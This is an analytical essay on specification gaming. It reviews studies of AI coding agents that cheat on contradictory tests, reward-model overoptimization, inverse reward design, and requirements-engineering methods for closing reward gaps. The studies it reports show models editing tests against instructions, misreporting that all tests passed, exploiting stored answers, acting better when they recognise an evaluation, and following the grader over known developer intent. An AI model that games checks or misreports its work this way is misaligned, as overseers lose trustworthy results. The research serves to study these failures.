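*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects cheating without asking a model what it knew. It alters the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. Agents had instructions to follow the description over the tests, so a program that matched the description had to fail, and any pass counted as cheating.

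On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time when the researchers changed one expected answer, and 54 percent of the time when they added a test that contradicted another. On short programming problems with one changed answer, it cheated 2.9 percent of the time. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, while others wrote code that behaved differently on the faulty test.

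These figures come from the strictest of several prompts, which told the agent to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the description. The loosest prompt told the agent to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, and did not say which mattered more. In a separate experiment, agents could end a run by asking for a human.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tried stricter instructions on 22 models in a test of hacking skill. The strictest version listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The table shows how much these changes reduced cheating.

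| Models and tasks | What changed | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | Told to stop and report faulty tests | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | Told to stop and report faulty tests | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, real projects | Told to stop and report faulty tests | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, real projects | Told to stop and report faulty tests | 55% | 50% |
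| GPT-5, real projects | Could also end the run by asking for a human | 54% | 9% |
| o3, real projects | Could also end the run by asking for a human | 49% | 12% |
| 22 models, hacking tasks | Forbidden actions and penalties spelled out | 33.0% | 8.5% |

The instruction to stop and report faulty tests supplies a priority, one of the relations among parts that refinement can lose. It left the tests themselves unchanged, yet it almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems. So context can matter even when it has no effect on the score, contrary to the strongest form of the objection. But the same instruction did little on larger tasks, where the option to hand over to a human helped GPT-5 and o3 far more. That option told the models nothing new about the purpose. It gave them a way to finish without either cheating or failing repeatedly. (It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.)

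Some of what these studies count as cheating may not defeat the user's purpose. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) also used tests that contradicted the specification. In 18 episodes, a Qwen model edited the test file against an explicit instruction and described the edit as fixing a bug. That description may have been accurate, since the researchers had made the test wrong on purpose. In other, more worrying episodes, a model dropped a rule that the specification required and then reported that all the tests passed. Across three models, only 72 of 264 cheating episodes (27 percent) included a clear explanation of the conflict, so in most cases the user would not have learned that there was a decision to make.

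### The newest models

Cheating rates rose sharply from one model generation to the next and then fell. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts across five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed a concrete exploit or misrepresentation, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. The table gives the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks with at least one violation.

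| Anthropic model | Violations | OpenAI model | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The rise fits the premise that a stronger optimizer exploits more of what a specification leaves open. When only one of two compared models cheated on a task, it was nearly always the newer one, so newer models were finding exploits that older ones had missed. The fall suggests that other factors also matter. Luo and colleagues do not attribute it to better alignment, because many violations consisted of looking up the real fix in a project's stored history, and the setups differed in whether agents could reach that history. The newest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, but this explains little of the change. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 still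 had a violation rate of 67 percent, compared with 11 percent for Fable 5.1.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on 20 tasks, likewise concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported. But a small experiment published the same month gives reason for caution. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34 percent of runs. Adding a line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

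The added line did not include the purpose of the task. Fable 5.2 may have inferred from the line that shortcuts were unwelcome, but it may also have been reacting to the prospect of being assessed. In that case, low cheating rates on recognizable tests would overstate how well it behaves elsewhere. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

### Context that the score ignores

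A defender of the premise can reply that the context reached the model but wasn't reflected in the scoring. METR's scoring program checked whether the numbers were right and how quickly they arrived, but not where they came from. The ImpossibleBench prompt included an instruction to put the description ahead of the tests, but the tests accepted programs that ignored it. In both cases, the scoring left out something that would have ruled out the exploit.

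This reply needs amending, because o3 gained nothing from a high score in METR's evaluation. As METR points out, its behaviour there is evidence of what training rewarded. The context must therefore have been missing from the training scores, which may have come from thousands of unrelated tasks. Even an excellent specification for today's task can't change what a model learned from earlier ones.

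In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader or the developer. They trained copies of a model on invented documents about what each party preferred. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

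| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version knew what the leadership wanted in both conditions and mostly did the opposite. Its sensitivity to the grader had also grown during training. These results show that a model can know both what is intended and what earns the reward, and act on the reward. The figures come from unreleased versions of an older model without safety training, so they don't describe products that people use.

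But if the premise now means only that something was missing from the score, it is true by definition. Specification gaming is behaviour that the score rewards and the intent forbids, so some part of the intent is always missing from the score. Saying so explains nothing about how it came to be missing, and a requirements engineer could do nothing with the information. The reply rescues the premise only by turning it into a claim about incentives, and that claim needs a link back to refinement before it can be tested:

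> **Premise 2, revised.** Exploits often score well because somebody had context that refinement failed to carry into whatever determines the score. The optimizer may or may not know that context.

For any particular exploit, this could be false in several ways. Nobody may have had the context. The score may already have reflected it, and the verifier may have made a mistake, as with much of the false credit in rubric training. Or the exploit might have scored just as well even if the score had depended on the context. ImpossibleBench tests how models respond to a gap. It can't support the revised premise about where gaps come from, because researchers planted the contradictions and nothing was lost in refinement.

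The benchmark violations that Luo and colleagues found are a better fit. The task builders presumably assumed that agents couldn't look up the answer, and would have insisted on it if asked. An automatic test can't easily check that an agent didn't look, but the builders can make the assumption true by removing the answer. Luo and colleagues did this for three tasks. After the final repairs, no agent they tested reached the protected material, and their judges found every new pass legitimate. One earlier repair had blocked the recorded route but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere, and a later agent found it. The domain assumption that agents can't see the answer covers every route, so blocking one exploit isn't enough to make it true.

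The revision also qualifies the fourth premise. If context matters mainly through its effect on the score, a careful record of reasons will reduce gaming only if someone uses it to change the score or the environment, or if the model has been trained to act on reasons it can read. Instructions alone have worked well on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made a broader version of the point about incentives in November 2026. RLHF trains models on people's ratings of their answers. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards models for scoring highly instead of teaching them to help people. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes Christiano as expecting better graders and repairs to known exploits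 to help for the next few generations of models. The criticism of RLHF doesn't depend on decomposition, since people can rate an answer without a list of criteria.

### Rewards that nobody split into parts

In RLHF, people typically compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives the standard account of what happens when a language model optimizes those predictions. Measuring people's preferences at every stage would have required a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, and the optimizer received only the second model's scores.

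The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept improving. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the learned reward model. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5 and returns to zero when d is about 12.2. Under the formula, the score always returns to zero at about 2.7 times the value of d where it peaks, whatever the constants.

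Later work extended the finding to training methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits those methods, with a strong model's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues had not found an explicit law for how the result depends on the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use their curves to work out how many more ratings would be enough.

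Judges that give a single overall verdict are also open to cruder exploits. The full version of *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. A "null model", which returns the same text for every question, reached an 86.5 percent win rate by exploiting the format of the judge's instructions.

Context can be lost here as well, because a person who prefers one answer to another has reasons, and the recorded comparison contains only the choice. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length. Asking raters for their reasons might reduce this loss. But the loss can't explain the result that Gao and colleagues obtained, because their gold model had no reasons to record. The learned model went wrong because it was trained on a limited number of comparisons and had to extrapolate to the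 rest. Gaming can therefore arise without stakeholders, elicitation or sub-goals, as long as the score differs from the goal in some places and an optimizer searches for them.

Decomposition adds a different kind of error. A rubric gives no weight to anything its writer left out, however much people care about it, whereas a learned reward can give some weight to a quality nobody named, because the raters reacted to it. A rubric can also combine its parts wrongly, which accounted for some of the damage in the medical experiments.

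But people can read a rubric. A physician can read thirty criteria and notice that none of them penalizes a buried referral, while nobody can find the equivalent gap by reading a reward model's weights. So the second objection shows that keeping context through refinement would not end specification gaming, though it might still prevent a useful share of it. To test this directly, researchers could spend equal effort writing a rubric and training a reward model, optimize against each to the same distance from the original model, and reuse the gold model to score the results.

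### Inferring the objective instead of refining it

Another response to unavoidable gaps is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the objective itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach, arguing that an agent should interpret the reward in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

1. The designer knows the true reward only implicitly and writes a substitute that produces good behaviour in a training environment.
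2. For each possible true reward, the agent calculates how likely a designer with that goal would have been to write this substitute. The likelihood is higher if the substitute's behaviour in the training environment would have served the goal well.
3. The agent combines these likelihoods with a prior, which is a set of initial probabilities for the possible true rewards.
4. In a new environment, the agent plans cautiously, taking into account all the true rewards that remain plausible.

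The second and third steps are an application of Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward, environment) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, environment) × P(true reward)

In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never considers lava, so leaves it out of the reward. A robot that maximizes the written reward will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

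An example with invented numbers shows how the inference avoids this. Suppose each dirt square carries a penalty of 1, and the training map offers a dirt path of six squares or a grass shortcut of four. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot along the dirt. If the true penalty for grass is 3 per square, the dirt path totals 6 and the shortcut 12, so the designer chose well. If it is only 1, the shortcut totals 4 and the designer chose poorly. Suppose also that the designer had two possible rewards, one for each route, and that the odds of choosing a reward grow exponentially with the true value of its result. The probability of writing the dirt-path reward is then 0.998 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Starting from even odds, the robot assigns a probability of 89 percent to the higher grass penalty.

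The same calculation reveals nothing about lava. No lava appeared in training, so a designer who feared it and a designer who didn't mind it would have been equally likely to write this reward. The robot's beliefs about lava stay exactly as they were before. In a new environment, it has to choose between these routes:

| Route | Written reward | True reward if lava is like dirt | True reward if lava destroys the robot |
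|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares of lava | 0 | −2 | −200 |
| Eight squares of dirt | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The lava route scores higher than the detour under the written reward. If the robot assigns a 10 percent chance to the lava being destructive, the lava route has an expected reward of −21.8 and the robot takes the detour. With a 1 percent chance, the expected reward is about −4, and a robot that maximised expected reward would cross the lava. A robot that judged each route by its worst plausible outcome would still take the detour, which is why the method plans this way.

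Inverse reward design keeps one kind of context, the limits within which a measure is valid. A zero for a feature in the written reward can mean that the designer didn't care about that feature or never considered it, and the training environment shows which is more likely.

A cautious robot would also refuse a harmless new bridge. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a remedy in which the system asks the user about the situations where it is most uncertain. Caution works only if the robot can recognize lava as new. If its sensors register only "a flat surface", the robot will treat lava as familiar ground.

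Designers can supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each training environment, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). The system then looks for a true reward that would explain them all. This method made the designers' work easier and improved the results. It is also a form of decomposition that preserves context, since each reward stays attached to the environment it was written for.

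The most serious limit of inverse reward design is its assumption, stated explicitly in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), that optimizing the written reward produces nearly the best possible behaviour in the training environment. This assumption failed in CoastRunners, where the boat circled the lagoon in the same game for which the researchers had adopted the score. An agent that assumed the designers had chosen well would take the circling as evidence that they wanted it. The key-value store that kept no data poses the same problem, because the exploit appeared in the benchmark itself. Inverse reward design is therefore suited to a reward that works in its original setting and is then used in a new one, but it offers little protection when a stronger optimizer finds an unexpected solution in the original setting.

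One possible repair is to treat the reward as evidence only about the behaviour its designers had pictured, such as ordinary racing. The agent would then treat circling a lagoon as unfamiliar, like lava, and act cautiously or ask a question. But this requires knowing what the designers had pictured, and they rarely write that down.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the agent plans with the objective it has inferred. In the numerical task, o3 could evidently infer what METR wanted, since its output described its own plan as violating METR's intent. But that inference did not guide its choice of action, and a better method of inference would not by itself change this.

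## Eliciting unstated assumptions before training

The fourth premise is that practices that preserve context would reduce gaming. The most direct is to ask people what they want and what they assume before anyone trains a model on the score. Requirements engineers have spent decades developing methods for this, but most of the evidence for those methods comes from software projects, where success usually means that people revealed more information. That evidence doesn't show whether the information would have stopped an optimizer from gaming the score, and the few AI trials that bear on this are small or simulated.

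### Interviews

Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed experiments that compared ways of eliciting requirements. Interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective. Sorting cards, ranking items and thinking aloud tended to do worse, and the analyst's experience didn't appear to matter. Davis and colleagues called these findings preliminary because researchers had not repeated most of the experiments.

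Research on elicitation is thin for such a basic activity. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, started with 564 publications and could use 26. These contained 30 studies, which covered 43 techniques and 50 outcome measures but produced only 100 results. The studies differed too much for a statistical meta-analysis, so the reviewers looked for agreement among roughly similar experiments. Some of the conclusions rest on little evidence. When Dieste, Lopez and Ramos added 13 studies in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, one of them overturned an earlier finding about session length.

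These experiments measure, among other outcomes, how long a session takes and how much information it produces. An interviewer who collects fifty harmless facts therefore scores higher on the amount of information than one who collects only the fact that rules out an exploit.

The kind of question asked seems to affect how many requirements users state. Browne and Rogich (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, compared three sets of prompts in an experiment with users. Prompts derived from a theory of elicitation drew out more requirements than the all-purpose questions "who", "what", "when", "where", "how" and "why".

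Interviewers can also learn from their own confusion. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, define tacit knowledge as anything a customer knows but, for whatever reason, does not pass on. They simulated 34 interviews in which 18 people, including an art historian and an agronomist, described software they wanted. The analyst noted 232 ambiguous remarks and found that admitting confusion often led the customer to reveal something new. For example, the art historian mentioned "connoisseurship", which turned out to be a method of attributing a painting by comparing its style and themes with earlier works.

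Misunderstandings are dangerous when they puzzle nobody, because an analyst will accept a wrong interpretation if it fits everything the customer has said so far. Ferrari and Gnesi (2018), in *Interview review*, found that reviewing interviews afterwards exposed a considerable number of ambiguities that had gone unnoticed at the time. The 2016 interviews all had the same analyst, and Ferrari and colleagues say they did not intend them as a rigorous empirical study.

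Language models could make interviewing much cheaper. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) analyzed 14 interviews to see how much of the preceding conversation an interviewer needs to form a follow-up question, then tested models on writing such questions. However, a model can find a plausible reading of almost anything, so it may ask fewer questions than a puzzled human would.

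For AI objectives, the interviews would have to change more in content than in technique. The owner of a key-value store never mentions that it must store data, because human developers already know that. An interviewer preparing a reward has to ask about requirements this obvious, which stakeholders will probably find tedious. There are thousands of them, so the interviewer also has to know which are worth asking about.

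### Asking why

Asking why each stated wish matters can narrow the search. Requirements engineers already do this. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, by van Lamsweerde and Letier, explains that "why" questions lead up to the goal behind a requirement and "how" questions lead down to its sub-goals. The closest technique in the reviews is laddering, in which an analyst arranges a user's answers into a hierarchy. Dieste and colleagues found that laddering gathers fuller information than sorting but is harder to apply than an unstructured interview.

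Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, turn the idea into a procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. The designer lists every objective of the task, asks why each is important, and repeats the question with the answers until they seem fundamental. The designer then picks something measurable for each fundamental objective. For a self-driving car, the result looks like this:

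| What people ask for first | Why it matters | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Minimize time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimize cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Minimize collisions | Peak acceleration, or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Minimize passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

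Moving from the first column to the second prevents the common mistake of rewarding a means instead of the end. A car rewarded for avoiding tolls might take a detour that costs more in fuel than the toll. Someone who asked why a racing boat should hit targets would soon have realized that the goal was to win the race.

The step from the second column to the third can lose context, as any refinement can. Peak acceleration is a poor proxy for collisions because it is high when the car brakes hard for a cyclist and very low when the car scrapes slowly along a parked one. The designer already has the right goal at this step and needs to ask how the measure could be wrong, so "why" questions don't help.

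Shi and Knox recommend a varied set of proxies when a system could game them, so that gaming all of them at once would take behaviour close to what the designer wants. This is sensible, but their reward is a weighted sum, and an optimizer can increase a sum without gaming every term. If an exploit adds 5 points on one proxy and loses 1 point on each of two others, it still raises the total by 3. The advice would work better with a rule that requires every proxy to reach a minimum.

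A later step of the procedure also works against the advice. To save on measurement, Shi and Knox remove variables that are already covered by others. A variable counts as covered if the designer has kept it, or if all of its direct causes are covered. Suppose the designer's diagram lists jerk as the only cause of passenger dissatisfaction. The procedure can then keep jerk, which a sensor records cheaply, and drop the passenger survey. A car that passed lorries smoothly but with only a few centimetres to spare would get an excellent score, and there would be no survey to expose the problem.

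Finally, the designer sets the weights by choosing between pairs of imaginary trips, each pair designed so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. But the procedure builds the trips from variables it has already selected, so they would not remind the designer of a missing one. Shi and Knox prove results about the efficiency of the later steps but report no experiment with users, so nobody yet knows whether people who follow the procedure write rewards that are harder to exploit. That experiment seems worth running, since even experienced designers often get rewards wrong.

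### Searching for conditions that defeat the goal

Incomplete requirements often result from failing to anticipate what could go wrong, according to Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*. Obstacle analysis makes that search systematic. Van Lamsweerde and Letier define an obstacle O to a goal G, given the known domain properties Dom, by two conditions:

- *Obstruction:* O and Dom together entail that G fails.
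- *Consistency:* O does not contradict Dom, so it could really happen.

Their library example shows how a goal can fail even when everyone behaves reasonably. The goal is that anyone who requests a book eventually gets it. The obstacle is that another borrower always takes the returned copy first.

To find obstacles, the analyst assumes that the goal has failed and works backwards through the domain properties to possible causes. Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise starting from goals specific enough to assign to a single person or component, since obstacles to a vague goal are equally vague. The analyst can then prevent the obstacle, replace, weaken or reassign the goal, or accept the obstacle and limit the damage.

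Specification gaming requires a third condition, that the specification can still be met, or the score can still be high, while O holds. For the CoastRunners reward, the analysis might go as follows.

| | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal G | The boat finishes the race |
| Specification S | The boat earns more points than human players do |
| Domain property D₁ | A boat that keeps circling in one place does not finish |
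| Domain property D₂ | Targets reappear after a boat has hit them |
| Obstacle O | The boat circles in the lagoon and hits the targets as they reappear |

O and D₁ entail that the boat does not finish, and nothing in the domain prevents O. D₂ is what makes the obstacle compatible with a high score, since a circling boat would otherwise run out of targets. Anyone who had watched the game closely would have known D₂, so an analyst who started from "the boat does not finish, yet it scores well" had a fair chance of finding the exploit before training. (This is easy to say afterwards.)

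Dom, the set of domain properties, must not include the hopeful assumption that high scorers race well. If it did, the obstacle O would contradict Dom, fail the consistency test and be removed from the list of obstacles. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, like Jackson, admit to Dom only properties that hold independently of the software.

To analyze the same problem using anti-goals, the analyst imagines someone who wants the system to fail, states that person's goal and refines it into steps. For a reward, the analyst asks how to get the most points without doing the job. The language model that wrote bad answers to earn full marks under draft rubrics automated this process, and its answers led to better criteria.

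The evidence for obstacle analysis in software comes mostly from worked cases. Van Lamsweerde and Letier applied it to an ambulance dispatching system in London, but they chose that system partly because its failures were already public, so the exercise can't show what the method would have found in advance. The method can also take a lot of work, and they recommend an exhaustive search only for goals such as safety and security.

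### A regret-based version for AI agents

Almohammadi and colleagues extended obstacle analysis to AI agents in 2026. In their method, designers hold a workshop to answer the question "How could the system succeed functionally but fail ethically or safely?" For each answer, they write down the situation, what the system did, what happened, what it could have done instead and how that would have turned out. They then set thresholds for an index of regret, which rises when the agent keeps interrupting people and when people respond slowly, refuse or give up. Above one threshold the agent must switch to a more cautious action, and above a higher one it must hand over to a human.

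They tested this mainly in a simulation with 100 random runs of 100 steps each. When the agent's sensor froze, the full method never ended in what they call silent failure, while a version that relied on the sensor alone did so in 96 percent of runs. The full method also intervened after about 4 steps instead of 72. But a method that depends on a sensor will do badly when the sensor stops working, and the researchers chose the probabilities that determined how the simulated people behaved. So the result shows that the rules work as designed if the world resembles the simulation.

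A second test used recorded behaviour from seven language models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 208 harmful requests to AI agents. The researchers applied their thresholds to the records and counted how many more requests the thresholds would have blocked.

| Model | Blocked before | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Five other models | 0–6.8% | Changed by 0.6 points or less |

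The method helped only the models that already refused most harmful requests. Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that it adds to safety training and cannot replace it. The two improvements are hard to interpret because the researchers chose the index's severity weight for each category of harm, and because every request was harmful, so a rule that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The benchmark also does not measure specification gaming. The workshop question seems more useful than the index for designing rewards, but neither test isolated the question's effect.

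### Showing people concrete cases

People who can't list their assumptions can often recognize a violation when they see one. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system for programmers that uses this ability.

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
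3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It shows the user one test, and the user answers that the behaviour is right, that it is wrong, or that the function isn't meant to handle such an input.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and asks again.

One description specified a function that recognizes "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might prompt the user to decide whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. A user who had only pairs in mind would say no, resolving an ambiguity in the description.

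To choose the most informative test, TiCoder divides the candidates into those that pass it and those that fail, and calculates

score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

With eight candidate programs, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, a test that splits them two and six scores 0.33, and a test on which they all agree scores 0. If every question halves the candidates, five questions are enough to pick out one program from 32.

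Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, reports that the fifteen programmers who tried it judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with its help and 40 percent without. They also reported less mental effort when using it. In a larger test with four language models, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference solution that always answered correctly. Within five questions, the chance that TiCoder's first suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users make mistakes, and Fakhoury and colleagues doubt that the approach would work where people can't easily tell whether a test is right.

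The improvement from 40 to 84 percent is the best evidence here that a little elicitation changes an outcome people care about, though it comes from one small study of short functions. It also fits Naur's account of a compiler whose original programmers could judge a proposal immediately.

Applying the method to AI objectives would require a different source of candidates. TiCoder asks about points on which its candidates disagree, and the candidates are ordinary attempts at the task. Ordinary attempts at a key-value store all keep the data, so they would all pass a test that stores an unpredictable value and reads it back. The test would score 0, and the user would never see it. Even if one candidate in eight were the program that keeps no data, the test would score only 0.14 and rank below any formatting question that split the candidates evenly. A version for reward functions would need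 candidates found by searching for high reward, and it would have to ask first about those whose reward was suspiciously high. The rubrics that changed during training worked somewhat like this, with a language model in the user's place.

### Asking about mistaken beliefs

A designer can also know exactly what they want and still write a bad reward because they are wrong about how the system or its surroundings work. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) begins with a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor has confused them. The supervisor rewards pressing the switch they believe is safe, and the robot ends up in the unsafe state.

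Their definitions separate what people expect from the reward they write. An expectation is a limit on how often the robot should be in certain states, such as never entering them or entering them at least once. A reward is sufficient in the human's eyes if every plan the human thinks it could produce would meet the expectations. It is misspecified if some plan that maximizes it in the real environment would violate an expectation.

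Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward can both satisfy the supervisor and work in reality. This happens in the switch example, where the supervisor will accept only rewards that favour the wrong switch. The proof relies on the robot acting only once, so that the reward can apply only to pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the confusion about switches would do no harm. This is a good reason to base rewards on conditions in the world where possible, though sometimes no one can detect those conditions.

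Since expectations survive a mistaken belief better than rewards do, the method tries to recover them:

1. Take the environment as the human believes it to be, and find all the plans that would maximize the written reward there.
2. List the states that none of these plans visits, which the human may want to avoid, and the states that all of them visit, which may be goals.
3. In the real environment, look for a plan that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second.
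4. If there is no such plan, ask the human about the states that cause the conflict ("do I need to avoid this?"), shorten the lists and try again.

This comes close to a repair that inverse reward design seemed to need, treating a reward as evidence only about the behaviour its designers had pictured. Suppose the boat's designers believed that targets never reappear, so they expected every top-scoring boat to go round the whole course and cross the finish line. Crossing the line would then be on the second list, and the method would look for a plan that included it, however many points the boat could score in the lagoon.

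The experiments used five kinds of small grid world, in which a simulated human was wrong about something, such as the position of an obstacle. The method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, on grids of up to 144 squares, and by design its plans broke no expectations. Plans from a simplified version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But the simulated human answered every question truthfully, and the method was given all of that human's beliefs, which are the hardest information to get from a real designer.

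Nobody could list all the states a coding agent might reach, either, but a rougher version might still be practical. Before training, designers could write down what they expect a top-scoring solution to look like, and reviewers could then investigate any solution that doesn't fit. The designers of the key-value benchmark would surely have predicted that a store's memory use grows as it takes in more data. They could have made that prediction without imagining the exploit, and the exploit would have violated it.

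### What nobody foresees

All of these practices are limited by what people know or can imagine. In obstacle analysis, a set of obstacles is complete if the goal is certain to be met whenever none of them occurs, and van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness is relative to what is known about the domain. Their example is an assumption that caused trouble at Warsaw, that an aircraft moving on the runway has turning wheels. An analyst might list three obstacles: the wheels are not out, they are blocked, or the aircraft is skimming on water. The list is complete only if nothing else could stop the wheels from turning, and an analyst can't establish that by logic alone. Likewise, nobody could have listed "the robot hooks its legs together and slides" without first knowing that the simulator's physics allowed it.

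An optimizer has no such limit, and this matters more as optimizers get stronger. Suppose, for example, that a reward has 20 possible exploits, and the designers fix the 15 that elicitation uncovers. Suppose also that a search finds each of the remaining five with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that it finds at least one.

| | All 20 exploits open | 5 exploits open |
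|---|---|---|
| Weak search (5% chance for each) | 64% | 23% |
| Strong search (50% chance for each) | Nearly 100% | 97% |

The interviews and workshops that prevent most gaming by a weak optimizer barely affect how often a strong one succeeds at gaming. They may still be worthwhile if the 15 exploits were the most harmful ones, but the most harmful exploits are not necessarily the easiest for people to foresee.

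Elicitation can continue after training begins. When a strong search finds an exploit, it produces an example that stakeholders can judge, even if they could never have predicted it. In the table's scenario, a team that fixed one exploit after each trial run would need at most five more rounds, if each fix worked and opened no new gaps.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for machine-learning systems. It treats each observed failure as a sign of an obstacle and uses that obstacle to revise the domain assumptions, the requirements or the specification. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian in bad weather, the failure casts doubt on the assumption that the car can see clearly. If the weather was fine and the pedestrian was a small child, the failure casts doubt on the assumption that the system can detect any pedestrian in good conditions. A team therefore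 needs to record more than the missed detection to know which assumption to revise. In the second case, it could, for example, train the system on more scenes with children or make the car brake when it is unsure.

Repeated elicitation works only if someone notices the exploit, which the score won't reveal because an exploit also scores well. People have to examine how the system achieved its best results, and the trial has to take place where an exploit can do no lasting damage. The trial would also show designers too little if the system behaved better when it recognized a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done when a line in its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

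The team must also draw the right lesson from each example. If the boat's designers had only penalized circling, the boat could have gone back and forth between the targets instead. Asking "why" is useful again here, and the question is probably easier to answer than it was before training. Someone who watches the boat circle the lagoon and has to explain what is wrong will say that it was supposed to finish the race, which also rules out going back and forth.

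## Tracing requirements and recording reasons

A designer who watches the boat circle the lagoon can explain what is wrong, but the explanation only helps if it reaches whoever changes the reward next. That person may join the project a year later and know the formula but not its purpose. Requirements engineers pass on this knowledge by tracing requirements and recording a rationale, the reason each requirement exists. If the fourth premise is right, keeping such records for AI objectives should reduce gaming.

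### A specification organized by purpose

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, developed a type of document for this called an intent specification. Leveson, Reese and Heimdahl point out in *SpecTRM* that projects often leave their reasons unrecorded, so a maintainer who doesn't know why a feature is there may remove it by accident. Recording the reasons helps only if people can find the right one when making a change, so an intent specification keeps each reason beside the item it explains.

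In an ordinary specification, each level describes what the system does and the next level down describes how. Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist, in *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design*, argue that readers cannot infer a design's purpose from this information. In an intent specification, each level also gives the reasons for the level below, with links in both directions. Level 0 holds management plans. Level 1 holds the system's goals, requirements, safety constraints and assumptions about its surroundings. Level 2 holds the principles behind the design, level 3 a model of the system's outward behaviour, level 4 the detailed design, and level 5 the code and hardware. Level 6 holds records from operation.

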